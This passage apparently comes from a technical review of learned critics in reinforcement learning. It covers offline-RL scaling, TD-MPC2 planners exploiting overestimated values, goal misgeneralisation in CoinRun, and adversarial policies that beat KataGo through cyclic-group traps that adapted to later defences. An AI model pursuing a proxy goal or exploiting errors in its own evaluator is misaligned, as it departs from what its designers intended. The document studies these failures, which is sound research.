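A large enough dataset might contain every action the agent needs to judge. Park and colleagues tested this with datasets of up to 1 billion steps per task, about a thousand times the usual size. A simulated robot arm had to rearrange eight cubes or solve one of two versions of the button puzzle Lights Out, and a simulated humanoid had to walk through a giant maze. Scripted controllers produced the data by moving around, stacking cubes or pressing buttons at random.

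The experiments removed other sources of difficulty where possible. The agents received exact positions instead of images, and the test goals didn't require them to handle unfamiliar situations. On easier versions with two cubes or 16 buttons, the standard methods generally improved with more data, which suggests that the scripts covered enough actions.

On the hard versions they mostly stopped improving. These are the success rates for the puzzle with 20 buttons.

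| Recorded steps | IQL | SAC+BC | SAC+BC with 25-step targets | SHARSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 8% | 17% | 0% | 0% |
| 10 million | 20% | 19% | 40% | 95% |
| 100 million | 20% | 19% | 71% | 96% |
| 1 billion | 19% | 16% | 71% | 96% |

From 10 million steps on, IQL reached one of the five test goals almost every time and never reached the other four. Neither a network with 591 million parameters, 35 times the original size, nor training five times as long solved the problem for SAC+BC.

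The two columns on the right show methods that bootstrap less often. SAC+BC with 25-step targets adds up 25 recorded costs before it uses the critic's estimate. Park and colleagues' SHARSA does the same and also splits the policy in two. One part proposes 32 subgoals that recorded behaviour could reach in 25 steps, and the critic picks the best. The other part imitates recorded behaviour to reach that subgoal. Neither method worked with only 1 million steps.

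### Errors that build up over a long task

Park and colleagues blame the length of the tasks. They tested this on a simulated combination lock with 256 to 4,096 states in a row. In each state, one action moves the agent forward and the other sends it back to the start. Every step costs 1 until the agent reaches the end, and there is no discounting. The data covered every state and action evenly.

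One experiment compared a critic trained on one-step targets with one trained on 64-step targets. Both fitted their own targets about equally well, but the one-step critic's predictions were much further from the true future cost, and their error grew with distance from the end of the lock. The one-step critic's success rate also fell faster as the lock got longer. A prediction at the start of the longest lock depends on about 4,096 successive copies with one-step targets, but only 64 with 64-step targets.

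Because no action was missing from these data, the failure wasn't extrapolation error. More data can cover untried actions but doesn't shorten the chain of copies. The experiment also shows that low training error is poor evidence of a good critic, since it measures only the distance to targets that may be wrong.

Bootstrapping explains only some of the failures. With eight cubes, SAC+BC scored 0% even with 50-step targets and a billion steps of data, while a method with no critic, which only imitates the recorded data through subgoals, scored 27%. Part of the difficulty on this task lay in the policy. SHARSA's score on the same task fell from 36% with 100 million steps of data to 21% with a billion. CRL, which doesn't bootstrap, scored 84% in the maze with 10 million steps, compared with 25% for SAC+BC. On the 20-button puzzle, however, CRL scored only 19% with a billion steps.

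Longer targets also have a drawback, because they follow whatever the recorded driver did. Suppose one recorded trip goes from X through A and B to the dock, another goes from A through C, and X has an immediate cost of 1. One-step targets can join the start of the first trip to the end of the second, which gives X the correct target of 1 + 0.9 × 1.63 = 2.47. A target that follows the trip through B gives 2.71. *Horizon Reduction as Information Loss in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that shortening the horizon can discard the information needed to identify the best policy, however much data there is.

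Several groups have therefore tried to vary the length. *Horizon-Scalable Q-Learning* (Xu, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) extends a target through a recorded action only if the critic rates that action at least as highly as the best of several actions sampled from an imitation policy. In the example, the target would stop at A if the critic already ranks C above B. The method thus relies on the critic to rank nearby actions, and this ranking may be right even when the critic's long-range predictions are wrong. Xu and colleagues report that the method avoids both kinds of failure on a combination lock. *Horizon Adaptive Offline Policy Learning via Value Stitching* (Zheng, Zhan and Yan, 2026) presents a method that learns which length and subgoal to use, and reports better results than fixed lengths across 50 tasks.

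Others replace recorded actions with simulated ones. *Scalable Offline Model-Based RL with Action Chunks* (2025) uses a world model that predicts the result of a whole sequence of actions, so long simulations need fewer predictions. *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Universal Horizon Models* (2026) predicts states at varying distances ahead, up to a limit, and reports gains across 100 tasks. Both methods can evaluate the agent's current policy instead of the recorded one, but the world model's errors replace some of the critic's. Each method's developers ran the comparisons, mostly on tasks from OGBench, which Park and colleagues also used.

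### What changes when the agent can explore

Offline experiments isolate extrapolation by preventing the agent from collecting data that would correct it, so they overstate the danger to an agent that can explore. Fujimoto and colleagues note that optimism about unknown actions can even be useful to an exploring agent, because it leads the agent to collect the data it lacks.

The overstatement is smaller for actions that are too risky for the agent to test or that its designers forbid, and for a planner that avoids the states its critic misjudges.

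Exploration helps less with the errors on the combination lock, because the data already contained every action in every state. An agent that explored the lock and trained on one-step targets would still copy its predictions through thousands of states.

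## Experiments in which a planner searches against the critic

LeCun's planner would be much more thorough than a policy network at finding states that the critic misjudges. TD-MPC2 plans in a similar way, and two research groups have measured how far its critic's predictions differ from actual outcomes. TD-MPC2 uses rewards rather than costs, so its planner looks for the highest score.

### How TD-MPC2 chooses an action

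Spieler and Behnke (2026), in *Dream-MPC*, describe the planning procedure, which engineers call MPPI:

1. The encoder turns the latest observation into an embedding.
2. The planner samples 512 sequences of three actions. The policy network proposes 24 of them, and the rest come from a normal distribution centred on the previous plan, shifted forward by one step.
3. The world model simulates each sequence, and the reward model predicts the reward at each step.
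4. The planner adds up the three discounted rewards, plus γ³ times the critic's value for the last state.
5. It refits the mean and spread of the distribution to the 64 best sequences, giving more weight to those with higher scores, and samples again. It does this six times, or eight if the robot has at least 20 separate controls.
6. The agent carries out the first action only, then plans again.

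Choosing a single action in six rounds takes 512 × 6 × 3 = 9,216 world-model predictions. The planner still looks only three steps ahead, so the critic supplies most of the score. With a reward of 1 at every step and γ = 0.99, the simulated steps contribute 2.97 of a total value of 100, and the critic contributes the other 97.03.

The critic learns the value of following the policy network, not the planner. Its one-step target is r + γQ(s′, a′). The reward r and next state s′ come from the agent's memory, which the planner filled, but a′ is the action that the policy network would take in s′.

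### How wrong the critic was

To find the true values, Lin and colleagues ran the policy network without the planner for 100 episodes and averaged its discounted returns. They compared this average with the critic's prediction at the start of an episode, over three training runs per task.

| Task | Separate controls | Overestimate | Prediction if the true value were 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper-Stand (one-legged robot) | 4 | 15% | 11.5 |
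| Dog-Trot | 36 | 231% | 33.1 |
| h1hand-slide (humanoid with two hands) | 61 | 746% | 84.6 |
| h1hand-run (the same humanoid) | 61 | 2,159% | 225.9 |

The errors were far larger for the more complicated robots. The number of controls can't fully explain this, though, because the two humanoid tasks have the same number and their errors differ almost threefold.

These percentages, including the 2,159%, measure the critic's error against the policy network, but the agent acts through its planner. The policy network alone controls the humanoid poorly. In Spieler and Behnke's tests, trained TD-MPC2 agents scored 136 with the planner and 8 without it for running, and 237 with it and 14 without it for walking over slides. The scores with the planner were about 17 times as high on both tasks. A critic that overrates the policy by a factor of 8 or 20 might therefore be much less wrong about the agent's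 behavior with the planner. These figures aren't enough to calculate the critic's error for the planner, because the two groups trained separate agents and the scores are undiscounted totals.

### Why fresh experience doesn't correct the error

Lin and colleagues blame the mismatch between planner and policy and illustrate it with the small graph mentioned earlier. The graph has six states, two of which are terminal. The planner knows all the rewards and looks one step ahead, but the critic overrates the worse terminal state.

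Suppose, for example, that the better ending is worth 10 and the worse one is worth 3, but the critic predicts 12 for the worse one. The agent must pass through a state with a reward of −5 to reach the worse ending from the left, but faces no penalty from the right. Without discounting, the scores are as follows.

| Start | Score for the better ending | Score for the worse ending | Planner's choice |
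|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 10 | −5 + 12 = 7 | Better |
| Right | 10 | 0 + 12 = 12 | Worse |

An agent that always starts on the left chooses correctly every time, so it never visits the worse ending, and the critic's false prediction of 12 for that ending remains uncorrected. A policy that headed for the ending with the highest predicted value would go there immediately and receive 3, which would correct the critic.

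In this example, a single start from the right would correct the prediction, so the error is temporary. It can last much longer in TD-MPC2, where the policy network learns to choose actions with high critic values, including overestimated ones. The critic's targets then use the values of those actions, while the planner keeps taking different ones. This is the same extrapolation error that occurs in offline learning, even though the agent keeps collecting new data.

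Lin and colleagues trained agents on h1hand-run for 2 million steps with planners that simulated either one step or three steps ahead, and the critic overestimated by a wide margin in both cases. With one step, the overestimate grew almost linearly throughout training. With three, it grew faster at first and then more slowly, and the agent ended up performing better.

### Training the policy to follow the planner

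The repair in TD-M(PC)² changes fewer than ten lines of TD-MPC2's code. Whenever the planner picks an action, the agent also stores μ, the distribution from which the planner drew it. The policy network π then trains to maximise

Q(s, a) − α log π(a|s) + β log μ(a|s)

The first term favours actions with a high predicted value, and the second keeps the policy's actions varied. The third is new and favours actions that the planner was likely to take. For one control with a normal distribution, moving a distance d from the planner's mean lowers log μ by d²/(2σ²), where σ is the standard deviation. Moving by 0.1 lowers log μ by 2 if σ is 0.05, but only by 0.02 if σ is 0.5. The policy therefore has to stay close to the planner's mean where the planner's distribution is narrow, and can move freely where it is wide.

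Lin and colleagues leave the planner itself unconstrained because they expected limits on its search to reduce exploration. They also leave out the third term early in training, until the predicted values pass a small threshold. On one humanoid task, this gives the agent about 100,000 steps to explore before the term is added.

The new term greatly reduced overestimation on all four tasks. The average final score more than doubled across 13 of the 14 humanoid locomotion tasks; the average excludes the other task, which has a different reward scale. On seven tasks with simpler robots, the average score rose slightly, mainly because of gains with the simulated dog, while scores for a humanoid with fewer joints stayed about the same.

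The critic may have improved partly because what it has to predict changed. A policy that copies the planner earns a higher return, so the same prediction would now overestimate that return by less. This still helps planning, because the critic's values reflect behaviour closer to the agent's own.

Another test by Lin and colleagues suggests that imitating the planner matters more than the balance between the three terms. They trained one version of the policy only to imitate the planner, not to raise the critic's prediction, and it did nearly as well as the full method on Dog-Trot and h1hand-run. The planner evidently found most of the improvements, and the policy mainly had to follow it. Lin and colleagues advise against using the pessimism of conservative Q-learning here because they say it would reduce the planner's exploration, but they don't test this.

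### A second set of measurements

Spieler and Behnke repeated the 100-episode comparison on Dog Run, another task with the simulated dog. TD-MPC2's critic overestimated early in training but underestimated by the end, and the gap was smaller than Lin and colleagues had found. Spieler and Behnke take this as a sign that the cause may be more complicated than steady overestimation.

The paper also tested BMPC, a variant of TD-MPC2 whose policy imitates the planner. Its critic had smaller errors and its training was more stable, which supports the idea behind the repair. TD-MPC2 trained without a planner also had small critic errors, but its critic had accurately learned the value of a poor policy, and the agent performed badly.

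In another experiment, which shows what such a critic is missing, they let BMPC's much better policy control the dog and used critics trained with three different methods to predict its returns.

| How the critic's agent trained | Predictions for BMPC's policy |
|---|---|
| BMPC | Slightly too high, but accurate for the best episodes |
| TD-MPC2 with its planner | Too low, but accurate for the weaker episodes |
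| TD-MPC2 without a planner | Far too low, and almost the same for every episode |

The critic trained without a planner had no examples of good behaviour in its training data, so it couldn't distinguish a good run from a bad one. Searching widely during training adds examples of better actions and corrects the critic's pessimistic errors about them, but it can leave optimistic errors about the policy's actions uncorrected. Both groups' results are therefore consistent if the planner's effect on the critic depends on which actions an experimenter examines.

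### Separating the critic's errors from the world model's

A plan's score can be wrong because the world model predicted the wrong end state, or because the critic predicted the wrong cost for that state. An experimenter could distinguish the two by carrying out the whole plan and comparing the state it reached with the simulated one. Any difference is the world model's error. If the agent then kept acting from the real end state, the costs that followed would test only the critic's prediction for that state. Studies of planners that use joint-embedding world models have done part of this.

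Destrade and colleagues trained an encoder so that distances between embeddings approximate a value function. They measured only how often the whole system succeeded, using 200 trials for each version of a task with a wall and a door, and 80 for a maze.

| What the encoder learned | Wall, small steps | Wall, large steps | Maze |
|---|---|---|---|
| To make the next embedding predictable | 55% | 89% | 54% |
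| Distances that approximate the value function | 63% | 94% | 49% |
| The same, with distances that can differ by direction | 71% | 96% | 63% |
| Directional distances and predictability together | 61% | 85% | 43% |

Learning a value function helped most when the learned distance from X to Y could differ from the distance from Y to X. This held even where the real costs are the same in both directions, perhaps because the extra freedom makes training easier. In the maze, the five-point gap between the first two rows amounts to only about four trials.

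The table can't separate critic errors from model errors, because the world model predicts embeddings and every row uses a different encoder. Destrade and colleagues infer from the failed plans that their value functions are inaccurate, but a bad simulation or an incomplete search could also have caused some of those failures. The last row suggests a conflict between making embeddings useful for planning and making them predictable, since the embeddings that gave the best plans were worse when the encoder also had to make them predictable.

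### The same world model with and without a critic

In *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models*, Sommer and Schilling (2026) ran a cleaner comparison by keeping each world model fixed. They scored plans either by straight-line distance to the goal or with a critic trained on recorded data to predict how many steps remained. One of their planners, CEM, works much like MPPI and simulated 9,000 plans per decision. They also trained a network, RP1, to revise a plan using the critic's prediction and its gradient, which shows how small changes in each action would affect that prediction. RP1 simulated only nine plans per decision.

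These are the success rates with LeWorldModel.

| Task | CEM with distance | CEM with critic | RP1 with critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two rooms, goal 25 steps away | 84.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Two rooms, goal 100 steps away | 13.3% | 73.0% | 99.3% |
| Robot arm, loose tolerance | 98.7% | 88.0% | 100.0% |
| Robot arm, tight tolerance | 80.3% | 63.3% | 95.3% |
| Moving a cube, goal 25 steps away | 74.0% | 80.0% | 92.7% |
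| Moving a cube, goal 100 steps away | 58.0% | 77.7% | 85.3% |

The critic was most useful in the two-room environment, where straight-line distance does not account for the wall. With PLDM, another world model, the critic helped the cross-entropy method (CEM) at 25 steps but not at 100, where success fell from 52.0% to 49.3%.

On the robot arm, the critic lowered CEM's success by 11 to 24 percentage points across the two world models. The arm moves through empty space with no walls to go around, so distance was already a good guide and the critic added little except errors. Success rates for ordinary MPPI and a gradient-based planner barely changed, ranging from 3 points worse to 6 points better. CEM had been the best of these planners when it used distance, so it may also have been the best at finding plans that the critic overrated. This is a guess, because Sommer and Schilling didn't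 measure the critic's errors on those plans.

RP1 solved the arm task with the same critic and world model, so both were good enough for it. It's less clear that RP1 succeeded because it simulated fewer plans. RP1 was optimised heavily against the critic during training, and the researchers then chose which version to keep by running candidates in the real simulator. That selection would tend to remove versions that exploited the critic, using feedback that CEM didn't have. RP1 also limits its actions to a range around those in the recorded data.

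Some of the remaining failures came from the world model. RP1 sometimes missed the cube when grasping, and LeWorldModel predicted that the cube would stick to the arm anyway. Even a perfect critic would have given the predicted result a good score. Sommer and Schilling collected RP1's attempts, including its failures, retrained the world model on them and then retrained RP1. On the 25-step cube task, success rose from 92.7% to 95.0% with LeWorldModel and from 85.3% to 93.3% with PLDM. Missed grasps that the model predicted would succeed became much rarer but didn't disappear.

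### When optimisation stops improving the result

*CriticJEPA* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) measured what happens as a planner keeps improving a plan's score. The system scores a plan by the distance between the simulated end state and the goal. Despite its name, it has no trained predictor of future cost, so errors in the score come from the world model. The experiment is still relevant to critics because a planner searching against a critic also optimises a learned prediction.

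The researchers used a simulated four-legged robot in a maze. They reset the simulator to the same state before trying each plan, so they could compare the predicted distance from the current subgoal with the real distance. Over 720 states, the first 10 gradient steps reduced the average real distance from 25.3 to 23.0. It was 22.8 after 30 steps and 23.4 after 90. The predicted distance kept falling throughout, and the gap between the predicted and real distances almost doubled, from 8.6 to 16.7.

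Liu and colleagues explain this by writing the predicted cost of a plan a as the true cost minus an optimistic error ε(a). The direction in which a gradient planner moves is then

−∇C_predicted(a) = −∇C_true(a) + ∇ε(a)

The first term on the right improves the plan, while the second makes the prediction more optimistic. A small error can have a steep gradient. If ε(a) = 0.1 sin(50a), for example, the error never exceeds 0.1 but its slope reaches 5. Where the true cost has a slope of 1, the planner could move in the wrong direction. The critic would still rank any two plans correctly if their true costs differed by more than 0.2.

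The researchers next tested how well the world model ranked plans from three sources. At each of 300 states, they carried out eight plans from each source and checked whether the model had picked the best of the eight. Random choice would be right 12.5% of the time.

| Source of the eight plans | Best plan picked | Average optimism | Real error of the plan picked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 steps of gradient search | 12.0% | 17.4 | 24.3 |
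| Recorded actions from similar states | 27.0% | 1.9 | 30.1 |
| A network trained to propose actions for the goal | 22.0% | 1.2 | 23.0 |

The model could rank plans that resembled its training data, but its rankings of heavily optimised plans were no better than chance. Some of that difference might arise because eight optimised plans are more alike and therefore harder to rank. That similarity doesn't affect the optimism column, where the value for optimised plans was about 14 times that for proposed ones. The model's rankings were best for recorded actions, but those actions gave poor results because they hadn't been chosen with the robot's goal in mind.

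CriticJEPA therefore samples plans from the proposal network, optionally improves each with a few gradient steps, and picks the one with the lowest predicted cost. A penalty keeps the improved plans close to the sampled ones. Over 450 episodes, it reached the goal 89.1% of the time with five gradient steps and 78.7% with none, compared with 67.6% for the original gradient search. Even with five steps, it needed about a twenty-sixth of the original search's computation.

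### When the critic corrects a wrong simulation

In these studies, the planner would usually have done better if it had relied less on its critic or world model. Relying more on the critic can help when the critic has learned from real outcomes and the simulation is wrong. *Optimal Control with Learned Critics under Unmodeled State Dependencies* (Schoch and Ryll, 2026) presents a planner designed for such cases, such as when an engineer has equations for a flying robot but none for the load swinging beneath it.

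Their planner consults the critic at every simulated step, whereas TD-MPC2 consults it only at the end. In terms of cost, the score of step i is

S_i = (1 − λ)Q(s_i, a_i) + λ(c_i + γS_{i+1})

where Q is the critic's prediction and c_i the cost of that step. With λ = 0 the planner relies entirely on the critic, and with λ = 1 entirely on the simulation.

Suppose a robot's model leaves out a slippery patch at a corner. The simulation gives a total cost of 2 for taking the corner fast and 3 for taking it slowly. The critic, which has learned from real trips, predicts 7 for the fast turn and 3 for the slow one. If the planner blends these totals once, at the first step, with a weight of λ = 0.5 on the simulation's total, the fast turn scores 4.5 and the slow one 3, so the robot slows down. It would choose the fast turn only if λ were above 0.8. Using the critic only at the end of the simulation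 wouldn't help much here, because it would be evaluating a state in which the robot had already rounded the corner safely.

The critic can learn about the slippery patch because its targets use the real cost of each step and the real next state. If the rest of the target comes from the planner, simulation errors can still affect that part. Schoch and Ryll also allow targets that sum the real costs of several steps before adding the rest.

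They report that their approach improved control on tasks with biased or incomplete models. The approach also learns a correction to the equations of motion, so the improvement can't be attributed to the critic alone. They warn that the planner "will immediately exploit critic mismatches", and they reduce the critic's weight where several trained versions of it disagree.

In the example, the critic's 7 differs from the simulated total of 2 because it is closer to the cost the robot would really incur. The planner benefits from this disagreement because the critic's divergence from the fixed cost is smaller than the simulation's error, so the case doesn't show that the divergence itself is useful.

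### How much search is worth doing

More search can mean simulating more plans, improving each one for longer, or looking further ahead, and these have different effects. Liu and colleagues gave the original gradient planner five times as many starting plans at the lowest level of its hierarchy, and its success rate fell from 72.0% to 70.0%. But choosing among 100 plans from the proposal network, with no gradient steps, gave a real error of 20.2, lower than gradient search achieved at any of the lengths tested. Comparing more plans helped when those plans resembled things the robot had actually done.

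Improving plans for longer gave diminishing returns. On one world model, CriticJEPA succeeded 84.0% of the time with no gradient steps, 94.7% with two and 90.7% with 20. The first increase is large, but the later fall is only six episodes in 150, which is weak evidence that the extra steps do harm. Sommer and Schilling found that RP1 improved with up to eight revisions and then stayed about the same.

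Whether to search depends partly on how well the agent performs without it. These are BMPC's average scores in Spieler and Behnke's tests.

| Set of tasks | Policy alone | With the full planner |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoid with hands | 428 | 769 |
| Dog and other simulated bodies | 706 | 711 |
| Robot-arm manipulation | 83% | 58% |

The planner greatly raised the humanoid's average score, mostly because of one task with much larger scores than the others. It barely changed scores in the second group and appeared to lower them on manipulation. The manipulation figures come from only 24 trained agents, most of which either always succeeded or always failed, so chance could account for much of the drop. With the researchers' own gradient planner, looking further ahead or taking more gradient steps also lowered BMPC's scores on some tasks. The researchers suspect that the world model becomes inaccurate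 beyond the three steps it was trained on.

A further risk arises in searching for mathematical solutions when a learned verifier scores unfinished work and discards the lowest-scoring steps, because it may discard every correct line of reasoning. If at least one correct line survives each round with a probability of 95%, the chance that one survives ten rounds is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. Searching the remaining lines for longer can't recover a discarded one. Sampling complete answers avoids this loss, although the verifier can still choose the wrong answer at the end, as in the best-of-n tests.

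The experiments support more search when the agent's first proposals are poor and its predictions can still rank the alternatives. They give little reason to keep optimising once the predicted cost is falling but the real cost isn't. Designers can find that point by carrying out a sample of plans at several levels of search effort, as Liu and colleagues did. They can also use these trials to decide what to change. If the robot ends up somewhere the model didn't predict, they should shorten the simulation or retrain the model on those failures. If it reaches the predicted state but then incurs more cost than the critic predicted, a longer simulation would rely less on the critic.

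## Trained agents tested in situations they never met: coins, keys and Go

A critic can predict reward correctly throughout training by tracking something that merely accompanied the reward. The mistake shows up only when the two no longer occur together, so researchers have moved the reward and tested agents that had already been trained.

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on simple video games, then tested them in situations they had not met in training. In CoinRun, a character starts at the left of a level, dodges enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward of 10 for reaching a coin and nothing for anything else. The agents learned from screen images for 200 million steps on 100,000 levels, but the coin was always at the right end, next to a wall. When the researchers put the coin in random places, the agents still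 dodged obstacles competently but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

Langosco and colleagues call this *goal misgeneralisation*. The agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue something other than the reward it trained on. They found the same pattern in three other games:

- In a maze where the cheese had always been in the upper right corner, the agent went to that corner when the cheese was elsewhere.
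- An agent that had learned to reach a yellow line had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem 89% of the time in 102 tests, leaving out cases where the red line blocked the way.
- In a game with keys and chests, the reward came only from opening chests, and each chest used up a key. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful. In test levels with twice as many keys as chests, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. Occasionally it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the pictures of keys in its on-screen inventory.

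The gem example is the weakest of these, because nothing in training indicated whether colour or shape mattered. The keys example is stronger, because the agent had learned to open chests and had opened many.

### What the critic had learned

These agents trained with PPO and acted without a planner, so their behaviour doesn't show what the critic had learned. Langosco and colleagues tested the critic separately, giving it 950 images from different stages of CoinRun levels, some with a coin in view and some without. The critic predicted much more reward at the end of the level than elsewhere, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference to its predictions at any stage. An agent at an end wall with no coin has no reward to come, so a high prediction there is an overestimate.

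They then made the end wall permeable. The critic's prediction peaked just before the wall, so an agent seeking the highest predicted value would have stopped there or turned back. Instead, the agent ran straight through in all 114 runs in which it reached the wall. The fixed reward was for reaching the coin, but the critic assigned high value to positions near the wall, and the policy tended to move right.

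The critic and the policy differed even though they shared the layers that process the image. In training, every successful run ended at the coin beside a solid wall, so neither was trained on anything beyond that point. Langosco and colleagues conclude that the two generalise differently, and warn that a policy could pursue the wrong goal even if its critic were right.

LeCun's agent would behave differently because its planner uses both the fixed cost and the critic. Suppose γ is 0.999, as in these experiments, the coin is 5 steps away, and the critic predicts a reward of 10 at the wall, 100 steps away. A planner that simulates at least five steps finds the coin's reward of 10 directly and scores that plan at 9.95. Running past the coin to the wall scores 9.05, so the agent takes the coin. With a shorter lookahead, the planner relies on the critic alone and heads for the wall. A policy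 trained to copy the planner could then add errors, as the CoinRun policy did.

### Why the training rewards couldn't reveal the error

In every training level, the distance to the coin was practically the same as the distance to the end wall. A critic that predicts 10γⁿ, where n is the number of steps to the coin, makes practically the same predictions as one that uses the number of steps to the wall. Both fit every reward, and more levels of the same kind wouldn't show which is right. Which one a network learns depends on which is easier for it to learn. Langosco and colleagues expect it to favour substitutes that are simpler than the real goal or that occur more often, as keys occur more often than opened chests.

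A few unusual levels can make training favour a critic that detects the coin over one that ignores it. Suppose that in 2% of levels the coin is elsewhere, and the agent reaches an end wall with nothing beside it. A critic that ignores the coin does best by predicting 9.8 at every wall, which leaves an average squared error of 1.96. A critic that detects the coin can reduce this error to zero.

Placing the coin at random in 2% of training levels greatly reduced the failures, and more randomisation reduced them further. Langosco and colleagues show these rates in a graph without stating figures. In the graph, agents trained without any random coins missed the coin less often than an agent that couldn't see it would have, so the coin had some influence on them. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that spreading the coins over the rightmost 20% of each training level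 was enough for the agent to find them anywhere.

The maze agent needed more variation in training. As the researchers spread the cheese over a larger region near the corner, the agent found it more often in random places, but it kept relying on location until the region was quite large. Designers therefore can't assume that a little variation will be enough, and they have to guess which features to vary.

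*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) identifies a weakness in training on randomly varied levels. If the coin is out of place in 1% of levels, an agent that always runs to the end still earns an average of about 9.9 out of 10, so fixing its behaviour raises the average by only about 0.1. *Regret* is the difference between the best possible reward in a level and the reward the agent earns there. This agent's regret is 10 in the levels where it misses the coin, so training that minimises the largest regret penalises the behaviour heavily, even though those levels are rare.

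The paper proves that goal misgeneralisation can persist after training that comes close to maximising average reward, but not after training that comes close to minimising the largest regret. In tests on simple grid worlds, agents trained on random levels pursued the wrong goal. Current methods that select high-regret levels did better, but did not always minimise the largest regret. The guarantee also depends on which levels the designers make available, because running to the end causes no regret if no level has a misplaced coin.

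Differences between critics for language models can also be hard to see in tests on familiar data. *Bringing Value Models Back* (2026) compares a generative critic, which produces text to reach its estimate, with a conventional one that outputs a number directly. On data like their training data, the generative critic's squared error was only modestly lower than the conventional critic's. Its advantage grew as the problems became less familiar, and on problems from the 2024 AIME its error was less than half the conventional critic's.

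### A very strong critic that misjudges rings of stones

In the board game Go, the rules determine who has won, so the fixed objective can be defined exactly as a cost of 1 for a loss and 0 for a win. KataGo, the strongest Go program that anyone can download, has a value network that acts as a critic of this cost by estimating KataGo's chance of winning. A policy network suggests moves, and a tree search simulates possible continuations before KataGo plays.

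KataGo is far stronger than any human under normal conditions. In July 2026 the world's top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, beat it 2–1 with a two-stone handicap in his favour, according to The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026). He said afterwards that he couldn't be confident of winning consistently with that handicap.

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained an opponent solely to beat a fixed copy of KataGo. The opponent loses to human amateurs, but it beats KataGo by luring it into connecting its stones in a ring, known as a cyclic group, then surrounding and capturing the ring. Its win rates against the strongest KataGo network of the time are below.

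| Positions KataGo searched per move | Opponent's win rate | Games |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1 million | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million | 72% | 50 |

Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is much stronger than the best humans when it searches 4,096 positions per move. In the games it lost, it typically predicted a chance of winning above 99% for most of the game. That prediction often dropped sharply only one move before its stones were captured. If a loss has a cost of 1 and a win has a cost of 0, the critic was predicting a cost below 0.01 in games that it went on to lose.

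To test whether the ring itself caused the error, the researchers changed the colour of a single stone. This broke the ring without changing who was ahead, which groups could survive or which moves were best, but KataGo's evaluation changed greatly. Inside the network, the change was concentrated in a few groups of units at one layer, and later training on ring positions altered the same units, but the mistake may begin earlier in the network.

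An earlier opponent exposed an even clearer error in KataGo when KataGo played without search. The opponent got KataGo to pass at the wrong moment, which ended the game. After its last move in each of 250 games, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at above 99.5%, but it won only 1.2% of them. The opponent's own value network estimated the opponent's chance of winning at 98.6%, close to the actual rate of 98.8%. A neural network can therefore learn to judge such positions, and Wang and colleagues suspect that KataGo misjudged them because they were so unlike its training games.

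People can exploit the ring weakness too. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the method from game records and won 14 of 15 games against the strongest program then available on a public Go server. He also won after giving the program nine extra stones at the start. A human professional would almost never lose with that advantage.

The error may have survived because KataGo trained by playing against itself. If neither side detects that a ring is in danger, the ring isn't captured, and the result seems to confirm that it was safe. The value network could then be right about games between two copies of KataGo but wrong about games against an opponent that detects the danger, because the true future cost depends on the opponent's play as well as the agent's own policy.

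### Why more search reduced the error without removing it

KataGo's search applies the exact rules of Go, so it never simulates the result of a move incorrectly. The value network evaluates the position at the end of each line of play, and the search combines these evaluations to compare moves. If a line continues past the capture, the ring is gone and the network correctly evaluates the position as losing for KataGo. A longer line therefore lets the search avoid the network's error about rings, but doesn't correct it.

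But the search mostly explores lines that its networks already favour. If a tenth of the simulated lines follow the right continuation at each move, one line in a million reaches a capture six moves away, and one in 100 million reaches a capture eight moves away. Real searches don't divide their simulations so evenly, but a slightly deeper trap can still require far more search.

Wang and colleagues tested the effect of search directly on ten game positions where KataGo had missed its last chance to win after searching 1,600 positions. When it searched 50,000, it found a winning move in five of the ten, and when it searched 500,000, it found one in eight of the ten. Using the same game positions each time ruled out the possibility that deeper search helps only because KataGo forms fewer rings.

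The opponent adapted, however. After it trained against KataGo versions that searched more, its captures came an average of 8.4 moves after KataGo's last chance to escape, compared with 6.4 for an earlier version. The researchers also took five positions from games that KataGo had lost while searching a million positions per move. Even when KataGo searched a billion positions in each, it chose a losing move every time.

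### How far the defences held

In December 2022, KataGo's developer, David Wu, set 0.08% of its training games to start from positions with rings. Within months, the original opponent almost never won. Wang and colleagues then trained their opponent further against the improved network, and it won 47% of games in which KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move.

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested this defence after more training, along with two others. They then trained new opponents against each finished program.

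| Defence | Opponent's win rate, 4,096 positions searched | Opponent's win rate, 65,536 positions searched |
|---|---|---|
| None (2022 network) | 97% | – |
| Ring positions in training (May 2024 network) | 75% | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and retraining | 59% | 42% |
| A vision transformer instead of KataGo's usual network | – | 78% |

With enough search, each retrained version won more than 95% of its games against the opponent it had trained on. But the next opponent found a slightly different ring. People barely notice the differences between these rings and can defend against all of them in the same way, so the program had apparently learned to recognise particular rings instead of the general danger. After the nine rounds of retraining, it lost 66% of its games to the original 2022 network when both searched 4,096 positions, so the retraining also seems to have weakened its ordinary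 play.

The defence made search much more effective against one new opponent, though not against the strongest one. The weaker of the two, trained with less than 5% of the program's computing budget, won 81% of games when the program searched 512 positions per move, but only 4% when it searched 4,096.

The transformer was a test of whether the weakness comes from KataGo's usual convolutional network, which builds up information about the board from small patches. Wu had suggested that such a network learns a local rule for deciding whether a group of stones is safe, and that this rule fails for large rings. A transformer can relate distant points directly, but it had the same weakness. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is responsible, although they don't rule out that a deeper transformer would do better. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024)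 presents a network that combines the two designs. Tseng and colleagues describe it as more robust but still vulnerable.

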